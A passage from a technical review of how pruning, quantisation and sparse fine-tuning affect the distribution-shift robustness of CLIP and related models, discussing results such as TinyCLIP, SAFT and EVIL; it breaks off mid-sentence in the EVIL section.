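Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They started with 200 million pairs from LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. For each test set, they removed the most similar training images until the rest were about as similar to the test set as ImageNet's training images are. They then trained CLIP on the remaining pairs and measured how well it did.

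This meant removing 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch but only 274,000 for ImageNet-V2. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, with relative drops of 11.08% and 5.99%. The model still classified 43.22% of the sketches correctly after the removal, so familiarity explains part of CLIP's performance but not most of it.

This matters less for comparing a dense model with its pruned version, because both were trained on the same data, but it does affect how to interpret a good score. A pruned CLIP that still recognises sketches may have kept something it learned from sketches during training, rather than an ability to handle new styles.

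Better test sets are hard to find. CLIP ViT-B/32, a smaller version, scores only 7.45% on iWildCam (photographs from wildlife cameras) and 12.96% on FMoW (satellite images), two established alternatives. Accuracy on both is already so low that any loss from compression would be hard to measure.

### TinyCLIP on shifted images

In *TinyCLIP*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2023) report the clearest scores for a pruned CLIP on these variants. They started from OpenCLIP ViT-B/32, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on the about 2 billion image-text pairs in LAION-2B. They learned a mask over whole attention heads, neurons and vector dimensions, with a penalty that pushed sparsity towards a target. They removed a quarter of the original weights at a time and retrained the rest on 400 million pairs after each step. Reaching 50% sparsity took 22 passes over those 400 million pairs.

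During retraining, the pruned model learned to imitate the original's similarities between images and captions. For image i and caption j in a batch, the target is

A(i, j) = exp(Iᵢ · Tⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(Iᵢ · Tₖ / τ)

where I and T are the original model's vectors and τ sets how sharply it favours the best match. Suppose a photograph of a husky appears with captions about a husky, a wolf and a teapot. Ordinary CLIP training would use the targets 1, 0 and 0. The original model might give 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01 instead, which also tells the pruned model that huskies resemble wolves. In a short test on a half-size model, this kind of training gave 55.5% on ImageNet, compared with 53.4% for ordinary CLIP training.

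These are the zero-shot accuracies after full training. The last row gives the change from the dense model as a percentage of its score:

| | ImageNet | V2 | A | R | ObjectNet | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense OpenCLIP, LAION-400M | 62.9 | 55.1 | 21.7 | 73.4 | 28.9 | 49.4 |
| TinyCLIP, 25% sparsity | 63.9 | 55.7 | 22.8 | 74.1 | 31.2 | 50.8 |
| TinyCLIP, 50% sparsity | 61.4 | 52.6 | 19.8 | 71.5 | 29.1 | 48.8 |
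| Change at 50% sparsity | −2.4% | −4.5% | −8.8% | −2.6% | +0.7% | −1.2% |

At 25% sparsity, TinyCLIP beats the dense model on every set. At 50%, it loses 1.5 points on ordinary ImageNet and an average of 1.3 points on the five shifted sets, so we see no sign of extra harm under shift. The 8.8% relative loss on ImageNet-A looks large mainly because the dense model scored only 21.7 there.

However, Wu and colleagues didn't prune the dense model in the table. That model was trained on 400 million pairs, while TinyCLIP started with weights from a parent model of the same design trained on 2 billion pairs, and was then trained to imitate that parent. The parent scores 65.7 on ImageNet. At 50% sparsity, TinyCLIP scores 4.3 points below it, nearly three times the loss in the table. Wu and colleagues don't report the parent's scores on the shifted sets. The experiment is good evidence that a half-size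 CLIP can be about as robust as a full-size one, but weak evidence about how pruning itself affects robustness.

Differences in training data could easily hide an effect of pruning. OpenAI's original CLIP ViT-B/32 has the same design as the dense model in the table and almost the same ImageNet accuracy, at 63.2, but it was trained on different data. It scores 31.6 on ImageNet-A, almost 10 points higher than the dense model, and 42.3 on ImageNet-Sketch, about 7 points lower. Both differences are much larger than any change in the table. If a pruned model is retrained on new data, the data alone may therefore change which benchmarks it does well on.

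### Pruned CLIP models with only standard tests

*MoPE-CLIP* (2024) shows that the retraining data can strongly affect the outcome. It measures the importance of each head, group of neurons or layer by removing it and checking how much retrieval worsens on MSCOCO, a set of captioned photographs. The researchers used this measure to cut CLIP ViT-L/14 from 389 million to 128 million weights, then retrained the smaller model on one of three collections of images and captions.

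After retraining on 3 million pairs, the smaller model chose the right MSCOCO caption 52.8% of the time, compared with 56.3% for dense CLIP. On ImageNet it scored 44.5, against 75.5 for the dense model. The retrieval result alone therefore understates how much the model lost. MSCOCO was also an unusually favourable test because it had guided the pruning.

Retraining the same pruned network on either of two larger collections, CC12M and YFCC15M, gave the same ImageNet accuracy of 60.7. But the two versions differed widely on other tasks. The CC12M version scored 47.7 at recognising car models and 45.0 at recognising kinds of flower, while the YFCC15M version scored 16.6 and 66.8.

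Kang and colleagues avoid this complication because they prune without retraining. They tested CLIP on four ordinary classification sets, not on the ImageNet variants, but their results still suggest that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to what a pruned CLIP can do elsewhere. These are the scores at 65% sparsity:

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 78.45 | 97.04 | 87.50 | 80.19 |
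| PORTA | 31.38 | 90.49 | 62.29 | 18.27 |
| Wanda | 30.06 | 69.81 | 28.86 | 17.30 |
| SparseGPT | 25.96 | 86.35 | 49.23 | 12.09 |

PORTA and Wanda score within 1.4 points of each other on ImageNet but 33 points apart on CIFAR-100. SparseGPT does worse than Wanda on ImageNet but 20 points better on CIFAR-100. If masks with similar ImageNet scores can differ this much on other familiar datasets, they could also differ greatly on sketches.

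Kang and colleagues did examine one kind of shift, in the calibration data that guides pruning. They pruned CLIP to 60% sparsity using photographs from MSCOCO, Flickr30K or Visual Genome. Changing the source altered PORTA's accuracy by roughly 1% and the other methods' by up to about 5%. PORTA also needed little data. Across sample sizes from 16 to 2,048, its accuracy was nearly constant for all but the smallest. All three sources contain everyday captioned photographs, so this was a mild shift. The reported experiments don't include a case where the calibration images are photographs and the test images are drawings.

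Jaiswal and colleagues' CLIP tickets and Farina and colleagues' MULTIFLOW subnetworks also went through only standard tests, after fine-tuning.

### Fewer image tokens and rare groups

Researchers have tested image-token dropping on spurious cues in CLIP more thoroughly than weight pruning, but dropping tokens does not produce a sparse subnetwork.

Zawish and Davy (2026), in *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP*, measured worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever group of images a model handles worst. On Waterbirds, for example, the groups combine two kinds of bird with two kinds of background, and a model that relies on the background will do badly on waterbirds over land. Each method below kept half of the tokens, and the scores are averages over eight datasets:

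| | Average accuracy | Relative change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No compression | 79.9 | |
| FastV, keeps tokens with high attention | 79.7 | +2.3% |
| PatchRank, ranks tokens over several layers | 80.8 | −5.2% |
| PACT, merges similar tokens | 78.5 | −7.1% |
| Text-guided, keeps tokens that match the prompt | 59.1 | −36.7% |

PatchRank raised average accuracy but lowered it for the worst group, so an average score alone would have hidden the harm. The text-guided method failed because it ranked patches by similarity to the words "a photo of a bird", which background patches in Waterbirds matched better than patches of the bird did. Zawish and Davy suggest that the surroundings match the caption more consistently because they vary less in appearance than the birds.

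Removing the background isn't a safe remedy either. When Zawish and Davy masked it before dropping tokens, worst-group accuracy rose by 25.6% on Waterbirds and 82.5% on UrbanCars, but fell by 70.0% on ImageNet-9, where the backgrounds don't have the same stable link to the classes. They could predict the direction of the effect on seven of the eight datasets by checking whether background or object patches matched the prompt better. One of the seven was a tie, with a worst-group score of zero before and after. Excluding it leaves six out of seven, just short of statistical significance.

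### Storing CLIP in fewer bits

Quantisation has the most evidence. In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) applied 16 quantisation methods to ten models, including several versions of CLIP and relatives such as SigLIP and CoCa. Eight of the methods round a finished model's numbers, and the other eight also train the model on 1,000 image-caption pairs to work with the rounded values. The weights had 8, 6 or 4 bits, and the activations (the values that pass between layers) always had 8.

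For each combination of model and method, they varied the number of bits, the calibration data, the random seed, and whether they quantised the text encoder too. This gave 8,640 quantised models, each evaluated 82 times, for a total of about 708,000 evaluations. All of these evaluations concern the same ten pre-trained models, so the evidence is less broad than the total suggests.

The effect depended on the kind of shift. At 8 bits, robustness to synthetic corruption improved by an average of 8.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet-V2, A, R and Sketch generally fell slightly. EVA02, a CLIP variant with relatively small image patches, lost the most accuracy.

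Several features of the test make the 8.9% less general than it appears:

- It covers only quantised models that lost less than 2% of their accuracy on unshifted images. In a different part of the study, on detecting unfamiliar images, the same rule excluded about half of the 8-bit results and 88% of the 4-bit results.
- It comes from CIFAR-10-C, with four corruptions (Gaussian noise, blur, brightness and contrast) at the middle of five strengths.
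- The definition is unclear. The methods section describes a relative change in accuracy, but the caption of the graph refers to a change in the robustness gap. For a model with 90% accuracy on clean images and 70% on corrupted ones, the first reading would raise the lower figure to about 76%, and the second to about 72%.

The synthetic and natural shifts were also tested on different datasets. CIFAR-10 has tiny images and ten broad classes, while the ImageNet variants require much finer distinctions. Bouguerra and colleagues observe elsewhere that quantisation tends to help more on low-resolution datasets, so part of the apparent benefit under noise could come from CIFAR-10 being an easy, coarse task. Testing the same models on ImageNet-C would separate the effect of the shift type from that of the dataset.

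According to the plain-language ICML 2026 summary of *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, compressed models "frequently outperform their originals". Quantisation can make a model more reliable, but it usually did not in a sweep of 20,160 evaluations at 8 bits. Calibration improved in nearly 40% of them, meaning that the model's confidence matched its accuracy more closely. Both accuracy and calibration improved in only 8.5%.

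*Recti-Q* (2026), a study of vision models for robots, found, however, that its quantised models lost robustness under distribution shift even when their accuracy on clean images held up. It therefore proposes repairing models after quantisation.

### Quantisation and spurious cues

Bouguerra and colleagues also tested whether quantised models rely more on backgrounds. They used CounterAnimal, which has photographs of animals in usual and unusual surroundings. For a model with accuracy A_N in usual surroundings and A_C in unusual ones, the relative spurious gap is

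RSG = (A_N − A_C) / A_N

Suppose a dense model scores 80 on the original test set and 60 on the shifted one, a relative gap of 25%. If the quantised version scores 76 and 53, its gap is about 30%. The gap would have stayed at 25% if the model had lost the same proportion of its accuracy on both sets, so the increase reflects more than a general loss of accuracy.

These are the increases in the gap, in percentage points:

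| | 8-bit weights | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rounding | 2.6 | 2.8 | 12.5 |
| Rounding with further training | 1.6 | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Rotation with learned step sizes | −0.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

The increase in reliance on backgrounds is small at 8 and 6 bits and large at 4. Rotation, the method in the last row, does much better. Simple rounding has to use a coarse grid when a few values are far larger than the rest. Rotation multiplies the weights and activations by matrices that spread those large values over many dimensions, which allows a finer grid without changing what the unrounded model computes. The extra reliance on backgrounds therefore comes largely from how the numbers are rounded, but even the best method couldn't prevent it entirely at 4 bits, a common setting for large language models.

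The experiments simulated quantisation by rounding each number and then calculating at full precision. This is a reasonable way to study accuracy, but it gives no speed-up. When Bouguerra and colleagues ran CLIP ViT-B/32 with an existing 8-bit library, memory use halved, but each batch took about four times as long.

### The spectral-filter explanation

Bouguerra and colleagues propose that quantisation works as a filter on CLIP's internal vectors. They collected these vectors for ImageNet photographs and used singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which the vectors vary and ranks them from most to least variation. For each direction k, they compared the strength of the original signal, P_S, with the strength of the rounding error, P_N:

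SQNRₖ = 10 · log₁₀(P_S / P_N)

Suppose rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in every direction. In a direction where the vectors have a standard deviation of 10, the signal has 10,000 times the power of the error (40 decibels), so rounding hardly affects it. In a direction where the vectors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the signal and the error have equal power (0 decibels), so rounding makes that direction nearly useless.

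The measured ratio did fall steadily down the ranking. According to Bouguerra and colleagues, the top directions carry coarse features such as overall shape, and the lower ones carry fine detail. Noise and blur mostly disturb fine detail, so a model that relies less on it should cope better with them. But it should do worse when it needs detail to recognise a drawing or to tell a wolf from the snow behind it.

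They also classified ImageNet photographs using only some of the directions. The quantised CLIP did better than the original when using only the first eight directions and worse when using only those beyond the 64th. This fits the explanation, since training with rounded numbers seems to move useful information into the directions that rounding leaves intact.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is only correlational. A stronger test would be to remove the lower directions from an unquantised CLIP and check whether robustness changes in the same way.

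*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) ran a similar test, and the results fit the theory less well. The researchers gradually removed the least important directions from CLIP's representation and measured effective robustness on ImageNet shifts. About 20% of the directions accounted for CLIP's high effective robustness, and removing the others had no significant effect on it or on accuracy. If robustness to natural shifts depended on the long tail of directions, removing most of them should have reduced it. The findings can still be reconciled, because 20% of a 768-dimensional space is about 154 directions, and the important detail could lie between the 64th and the 154th. The two studies also rank directions differently, one by variation and the other by importance to the prediction.

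Kang and colleagues found a similar imbalance on caption retrieval, an ordinary task. Removing the 5% of CLIP's features that varied most reduced the score from 68.56 to 0.02, while removing the 15% that varied least reduced it only to 67.28.

### Does the filter carry over to pruning?

Rounding and pruning cause different errors. In the example layer used earlier, the eight fine-tuned weights range from −0.5 to 0.9. Rounding them to 4 bits on an even grid from −0.9 to 0.9 changes each weight by at most 0.06. Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity leaves the four largest weights unchanged and sets the other four to zero, which changes them by up to 0.3. The filter account requires the error to be spread evenly over the directions in the model's vectors, and there is no reason to assume that pruning error would be. Bouguerra and colleagues also rounded the activations, and pruning has no equivalent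 step.

Quantised CLIP models did better on corrupted images, whereas the image classifiers that Hooker and colleagues pruned to 90% sparsity lost most of their robustness on noise. The networks, datasets and strength of compression were different, so the results are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason not to cite the quantisation results as evidence for pruning.

Bouguerra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between how much accuracy a model lost from simple quantisation and how much it lost when they set random weights to zero. A model with spare capacity seems to tolerate either kind of damage. This result concerns only ordinary accuracy, though, and two methods that reduce accuracy on familiar images by the same small amount can have opposite effects on robustness.

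Pruning methods that take inputs into account could act more like a filter. Wanda tends to remove weights attached to weak inputs, and PORTA those attached to inputs that vary little. If those inputs carry fine detail, removing these weights might help with noise but hurt on sketches. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Generative models

For generative vision-language models, most pruning studies report only standard tests. Kang and colleagues pruned Qwen2-VL, which writes its answers as text, to 50% sparsity and tested it on ScienceQA without retraining:

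| | All questions | With text context | With an image | With no context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 61.87 | 62.37 | 60.98 | 73.77 |
| PORTA | 54.30 | 56.50 | 51.46 | 72.13 |
| Wanda | 53.43 | 56.03 | 49.97 | 75.40 |

With PORTA, the model lost 16% of its score on questions with an image and 9% on questions with text context. Wanda shows the same pattern. The apparent stability in the last column is weak evidence, because the scores change in steps that suggest only 61 questions. These results suggest that pruning can harm a model's use of images more than an overall score shows, though they don't test distribution shift.

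Text-only language models have been through broader tests, and these are relevant because most of a generative model's weights are usually in its language model. *UniComp* (2026) compressed LLaMA-3.1-8B and combined three out-of-distribution tests into one score:

| | Out-of-distribution score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 76.99 | |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 74.42 | −3.3% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 74.03 | −3.8% |
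| 50% sparsity, SparseGPT | 68.53 | −11.0% |
| 50% sparsity, Wanda | 59.05 | −23.3% |

Quantisation did much less harm here, even though 4-bit storage makes the model smaller than 50% sparsity does. Sparsity alone doesn't determine how well a language model handles unfamiliar data, since the effect of pruning varied widely between tests and pruning methods. On Flipkart, a set of product reviews, both pruned models did slightly better than the dense one. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis test, the model pruned with SparseGPT kept the dense model's score of about 79.5, while the one pruned with Wanda fell to 46.15.

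The effect of compression also depends on the task. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) measured how pruning changes a language model's loss on mathematics, code and question answering. At 70% sparsity, Wanda raised the loss of Gemma 3 4B on mathematics by 2.1, so the average probability of each correct next token fell to about an eighth of its value before pruning. Magnitude pruning raised the loss by 20.6, which left the model useless for mathematics. Yet Wanda lowered the loss on question answering at every sparsity from 50% upwards. A lower loss doesn't necessarily mean more correct answers, but a short question-answering test could easily miss the damage to longer mathematical work.

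The closest test of a compressed generative model under image corruption also removes tokens instead of weights. *When and What to Prune?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements, on 10,030 variations of simulated tasks. The compression method, tuned only on ordinary tasks, cut the tokens per image from 256 to 32, and overall success fell from 85.7% to 84.5%. Success fell by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points for each of seven kinds of change, including camera position, lighting and background, with the largest drop for image noise. Image tokens are highly redundant in these tasks, so the result is encouraging for token dropping but doesn't show how π0.5 would behave with half of its weights removed.

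## Does training only a sparse subset of weights protect robustness?

Training only a small subset of CLIP's weights preserves its robustness better than ordinary full fine-tuning. But some methods that update every weight also preserve it, as long as they keep the model close to its pre-trained state, so sparsity itself may not be the cause. These results also provide little evidence about compressed models, because sparse fine-tuning doesn't remove any weights.

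### Removing weights and freezing them

A pruned model is m ⊙ θ. Sparse fine-tuning instead produces θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ, where θ₀ holds the pre-trained weights and Δ the changes made in training. A zero in the mask now means that a weight keeps its pre-trained value. Here is the same mask used in both ways on four weights:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained weights θ₀ | 0.8 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
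| Change from full fine-tuning Δ | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mask m | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pruned, m ⊙ (θ₀ + Δ) | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sparsely updated, θ₀ + m ⊙ Δ | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

If all four inputs are 1, the fully fine-tuned weights and the sparse update both output 0.9, but the pruned weights output −0.4.

The sparsely updated model has no zeros, so running it takes as much memory and computation as running the original. It saves storage only when someone keeps versions of one model for many tasks, because each version can be stored as its changed weights and their positions.

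### How full fine-tuning reduces CLIP's robustness

Radford and colleagues saw CLIP lose most of its advantage under shift even when they kept its weights fixed and trained only a classifier on its outputs, using all of ImageNet. Full fine-tuning changes CLIP's own weights as well. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, list these accuracies for CLIP ViT-B/16:

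| | Zero-shot | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.3 | 81.3 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 61.9 | 71.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 48.3 | 49.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.7 | 71.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.0 | 44.5 |
| Average of the four shifted sets | 59.5 | 59.1 |

Fine-tuning CLIP raises its ImageNet accuracy by 13 points but does not raise its average accuracy under distribution shift. A standard classifier that improved this much on ImageNet would normally improve on the shifted sets too, so CLIP's effective robustness falls. Its average accuracy on four other image collections also falls, from 86.7% to 83.1%.

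Fine-tuning can still help under distribution shift when CLIP performs poorly without it. On photographs from wildlife cameras that were not used in training, full fine-tuning raised CLIP's score from 11.0 to 35.6.

The losses probably occur because fine-tuning rewards whatever separates the classes in the training photographs and doesn't penalise the loss of anything else. For example, a model might learn to recognise dogs by their fur and lose features it needs for line drawings. Morelli and colleagues looked for lost features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each of CLIP's image vectors using a few features from a large dictionary. After full fine-tuning, only 19% of the original features were still in use.

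They then added a penalty λ‖r − r₀‖² to the training loss, where r is the model's vector for an image and r₀ is the pre-trained model's. This raised average accuracy under shift from 59.1 to 64.5, and ImageNet accuracy from 81.3 to 82.8. The penalty directly limits how far the vectors drift, so the improvement is good evidence that the drift causes much of the damage. The result also shows that sparse updates aren't necessary, because every weight in the image encoder was free to change.

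### SAFT

Nguyen, Uhlich and colleagues (2024), in *SAFT*, limit the change by training very few weights. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the pre-trained model on the N training examples and average the gradient of the loss L for each weight: w = (1/N) Σ ∇L(xᵢ, yᵢ; θ₀).
2. Select the 0.1% of weights with the largest |w|. (The paper calls this share the "sparsity level", although it is the share trained.)
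3. Fine-tune the model, resetting all the other weights to their pre-trained values after every step.

SAFT averages each weight's gradients across examples before taking the absolute value, which favours weights that most examples push in the same direction. Suppose one weight has gradients of 4 and −4 on two images, and another has gradients of 1 and 1. The averages are 0 and 1, so SAFT selects the second. Squaring the gradients before averaging, a common alternative, would favour the first. That alternative did slightly worse under distribution shift, averaging 60.95 compared with SAFT's 61.32.

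In the main experiment, Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/16 on 16 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. SAFT trained about 150,000 of the model's 150 million weights. They compared it with several other methods, including LoRA, which learns a small low-rank correction to the weights, and WiSE-FT, which averages the pre-trained and fully fine-tuned weights. They did no further training before testing on the shifted sets:

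| | ImageNet | V2 | Sketch | A | R | Shifted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 66.73 | 60.83 | 46.15 | 47.77 | 73.96 | 57.18 |
| Full fine-tuning | 71.55 | 63.59 | 45.25 | 42.32 | 73.52 | 56.17 |
| LoRA | 72.68 | 65.57 | 48.61 | 49.39 | 76.29 | 60.47 |
| WiSE-FT | 73.91 | 66.69 | 49.67 | 49.00 | 77.11 | 60.62 |
| SAFT | 72.71 | 65.84 | 49.69 | 51.60 | 78.13 | 61.32 |
| Random 0.1% of weights | 68.77 | 62.19 | 47.72 | 48.37 | 75.42 | 58.43 |
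| Smallest 0.1% of weights | 67.56 | 61.13 | 46.94 | 47.45 | 74.36 | 57.47 |

SAFT beats full fine-tuning by 5.15 points under distribution shift and by 1.16 points on ImageNet. Its advantage over WiSE-FT, which changes every weight, is much less clear, because SAFT is 0.7 points better under shift but 1.2 points worse on ImageNet.

Training a random 0.1% of the weights also gives higher accuracy under shift than full fine-tuning, but it raises ImageNet accuracy only 2 points above zero-shot CLIP's. Freezing nearly all the weights therefore preserves what CLIP learned in pre-training, and choosing which weights to train by gradient lets it learn more from the new data. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a larger share of the weights, ImageNet accuracy rose but accuracy under shift fell.

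The pattern was similar in two other tests. After training on ImageNet with SAFT, CLIP averaged 66.67 on ten other datasets, compared with 64.85 zero-shot and 61.71 after full fine-tuning. In the second test, CLIP was trained on half of the classes in each of 11 datasets. Full fine-tuning scored higher than SAFT on those classes (85.86 vs. 83.97) but lower on the other half (71.23 vs. 74.78).

SAFT also beat full fine-tuning under distribution shift on all five text tasks tested, and beat LoRA on four. For these tasks, the paper reports the best out-of-distribution results across different shares of trained weights, which somewhat favors both SAFT and LoRA.

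Nguyen and colleagues support the method with a bound on the error on familiar data:

error ≤ training error + O(√(d · log r / N))

Here d is the number of trained weights and r is the number of values each can take. Training a thousandth of the weights makes the last term about 32 times smaller. But with 150,000 trained weights, 16-bit values and 16,000 photographs, the square root is still about 10, even though an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound therefore gives a reason to expect less overfitting, but no useful guarantee for this experiment. It also doesn't cover shifted data.

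### Is sparsity what protects the model?

Later researchers disagree with SAFT about which weights to train and whether to restrict them at all. In *Sparsity Outperforms Low-Rank Projections in Few-Shot Adaptation*, Mrabah, Richet and colleagues (2025) also train very few of CLIP's weights at a time, but they keep changing the selection. They pick gradient entries at random, then keep the weights whose gradients have the largest running averages. They report that keeping only the largest gradients speeds up overfitting, which seems to conflict with SAFT's selection rule. The two findings may be compatible, because SAFT selects weights only once, using gradients averaged over the whole training set, while this method reselects them during training.

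Mrabah, Ben Ayed and Granger (2026) pose a more serious challenge in *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem*. They fine-tuned all of CLIP's weights on 1 to 16 images per class from 11 datasets, using either Adam, a very common optimiser, or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). With 16 images per class, average accuracy fell from zero-shot CLIP's 64.1% to 31.1% with Adam but rose to 83.0% with SGD. Full fine-tuning with SGD had higher average accuracy than SAFT, LoRA and the 2025 method for every number of images per class and all three sizes of CLIP.

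Adam divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large its gradients usually are. With only a few images, that estimate is too small, so the steps are too large. In tests with one image per class, Adam's first update was 82 to 213 times the size of SGD's. Lowering Adam's learning rate until its first update was the same size as SGD's raised its average accuracy on six datasets from 14.5 to 76.0, slightly above SGD's 74.9.

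This doesn't account for SAFT's results, because Nguyen and colleagues' fully fine-tuned model had not collapsed. It scored 71.55 on ImageNet, while Mrabah and colleagues got 39.7 with Adam and 73.9 with SGD from the same number of photographs. A better-tuned baseline might still narrow SAFT's lead. The 11 datasets measure ordinary accuracy, so it is unclear whether full fine-tuning with SGD would also match SAFT under shift. It plausibly could, since SGD kept the weights close to their pre-trained values.

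### The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis

Choosing weights carefully helped SAFT, but it seems unnecessary when language models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained random subsets of weights this way and froze the rest.

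They used three text-only models: Qwen2.5-0.5B, its instruction-tuned version and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and sorting names alphabetically. They tried 20 random masks that each selected 1% of the weights, and nearly all matched or beat full training. They then varied the share, using five masks for each:

| Share trained | Weights trained, 0.5B | Weights trained, 1.5B | Learning rate, relative to full training | Accuracy, compared with full training |
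|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 million | 15 million | 100 times | Similar or better |
| 0.1% | 490,000 | 1.5 million | 1,000 times | Similar, sometimes slightly lower |
| 0.05% | 247,000 | 770,000 | 1,000 times | Similar, sometimes slightly lower |
| 0.01% | 49,000 | 150,000 | 1,000 to 4,000 times | Much lower |

The paper shows the accuracies as graphs, so the last column is approximate.

Surprisingly, the 1% masks all work even though any two had only about 0.5% of their combined weights in common. Two random 1% masks would overlap by about the same amount, because both would select 0.01% of the model's weights, at least one would select 1.99%, and 0.01/1.99 is 0.5%.

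The four-weight example shows how this is possible. Full fine-tuning lowered the output by 0.2, and so did changing only the second and fourth weights. Changing only the second and third would have done the same. If a task requires the model's behaviour to change in only a few ways, many subsets of weights can produce those changes.

Adewuyi and colleagues argue that this kind of reinforcement learning meets that condition because each step changes the model's output probabilities only slightly. For a small update Δ, this change is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where the matrix F measures how sensitive the probabilities are to the weights. If F is large in only a few directions, only those directions matter. They estimate about 44 such directions in the 0.5B model on the sorting task.

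That estimate comes from 150 gradients, so it couldn't exceed 150 directions even if there were more. Under the theory, training not many more than 44 weights might be enough, but accuracy had already dropped sharply when 49,000 were trained. The idea is plausible, but it doesn't explain where training starts to fail.

Smaller random subsets needed much larger learning rates, but Nguyen and colleagues mention only one default rate. If they also used it for SAFT's random baseline, that subset may have learned little partly because its steps were too small.

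Adewuyi and colleagues did not test robustness to distribution shift. They suspect that random masks make a model forget more of its earlier abilities, because a random selection can include weights that full training would barely change. They also saw training collapse more often with random masks than with full training.

### Why random pruning still fails

UNITER scored 9.5 points lower on VQA with random pruning than with a chosen mask, even after retraining. This is consistent with the success of random updates, because a model with a random update mask is identical to the pre-trained model before training starts. A randomly pruned model has already lost most of its weights, and retraining has to repair that damage with the ones that remain.

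This difference is easy to miss because both kinds of subnetwork are called "tickets". Adewuyi and colleagues contrast their many tickets with the carefully selected ones of the lottery ticket hypothesis, but Frankle and Carbin's tickets also had to work with every other weight set to zero. Nguyen and colleagues similarly suggest that the weights SAFT selects form a subnetwork of the kind the hypothesis describes, but those weights are only 0.1% of CLIP's, and the experiments never test them without the rest.

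A weight that needs no training can still be essential. In the example, the first weight keeps its pre-trained value of 0.8, but deleting it from the sparsely updated model would change the output from 0.9 to 0.1. Sparse fine-tuning therefore shows how few weights have to change for a new task, but the model may still need many of the weights that stay the same.

The results are more useful for interpreting experiments that prune a model and then retrain it. Full fine-tuning can reduce CLIP's robustness even without pruning, so a pruned and retrained CLIP's poor accuracy under shift could come from the retraining rather than the pruning. Training only a few of the surviving weights, or penalising changes to the image vectors, might avoid this. But both methods keep the model close to its pruned state, which helps only if the pruned model still works. At 60% sparsity, MULTIFLOW left CLIP with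 a caption-retrieval score of 0.04 before fine-tuning, so there was almost no retrieval ability left to preserve.

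## Why might removing weights help or hurt under distribution shift?

Removing weights could help under distribution shift if some of them encode misleading cues, or if whole layers handle unfamiliar inputs badly. It could hurt if it deletes features that familiar data rarely need. One round of pruning could have all of these effects, but the explanations differ on which weights to remove and how much one must know about the shift to find them.

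### A biased network may contain an unbiased subnetwork

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, proposed that a network that relies on a misleading cue can still contain a subnetwork that doesn't. They start with a simple linear classifier, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose one feature always matches the right answer, and ten others each match it 90% of the time in training, independently of one another. A classifier that adds up all eleven features is right 99.99% of the time in training. If the ten features match the answer only 10% of the time in testing, its accuracy falls to 0.2%. Setting the weights on those ten features to zero makes the classifier always right in both training and testing.

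To look for this in a real network, Zhang and colleagues used coloured digits whose colour usually indicated the digit during training. They trained a network normally, then learned a mask over its weights. This search found a subnetwork that recognised digits well even when the colours changed at test time. However, they trained the weights on data A but learned the mask on data B, the shifted distribution also used for the test. The result can show that a good subnetwork exists, but not that anyone could find it before seeing shifted data.

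Finding an unbiased subnetwork in a trained network doesn't prove that ordinary training built an unbiased solution, because learning a mask is itself a form of training. Some of the methods that Diffenderfer and colleagues tested find accurate subnetworks in networks with random weights. Searching for an unbiased subnetwork in a network with random weights would be a useful control.

Zhang and colleagues turned the idea into a method called Modular Risk Minimization (MRM):

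1. Train the full network.
2. Search for a sparse mask, optionally with a loss designed for shifted data.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrain them.

This is the lottery ticket procedure, except that the mask is meant to favour features that keep working under shift. An "oracle" version also uses information about the test data in the second step.

### EVIL

Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Winning Prize Comes from Losing Tickets* that labels alone are a poor guide for choosing a mask. In their simplified model, a misleading feature may be removed only when it disagrees with the label, which is rare if the two are strongly correlated. If the feature matches the label 90% of the time, its weight has a 45% chance of surviving the search, only slightly below the 50% chance in a random mask.

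Their method, EVIL, therefore needs training data from several known environments, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. It keeps the largest weights at first and then revises the mask every 300 steps:

1. For each kept weight, calculate the gradient of the loss for predicting the label.
2. For each removed weight, calculate the gradient of the loss for predicting which environment the image came from.
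3. Remove the kept weights with the smallest label gradients, and restore an equal number of removed weights with the smallest environment gradients.

Suppose two kept weights have label gradients of 0.9 and 0.1, and two removed weights have environment gradients of 0.8 and 0.05. EVIL would swap the second weight of each pair. The number of swaps at step t of T is

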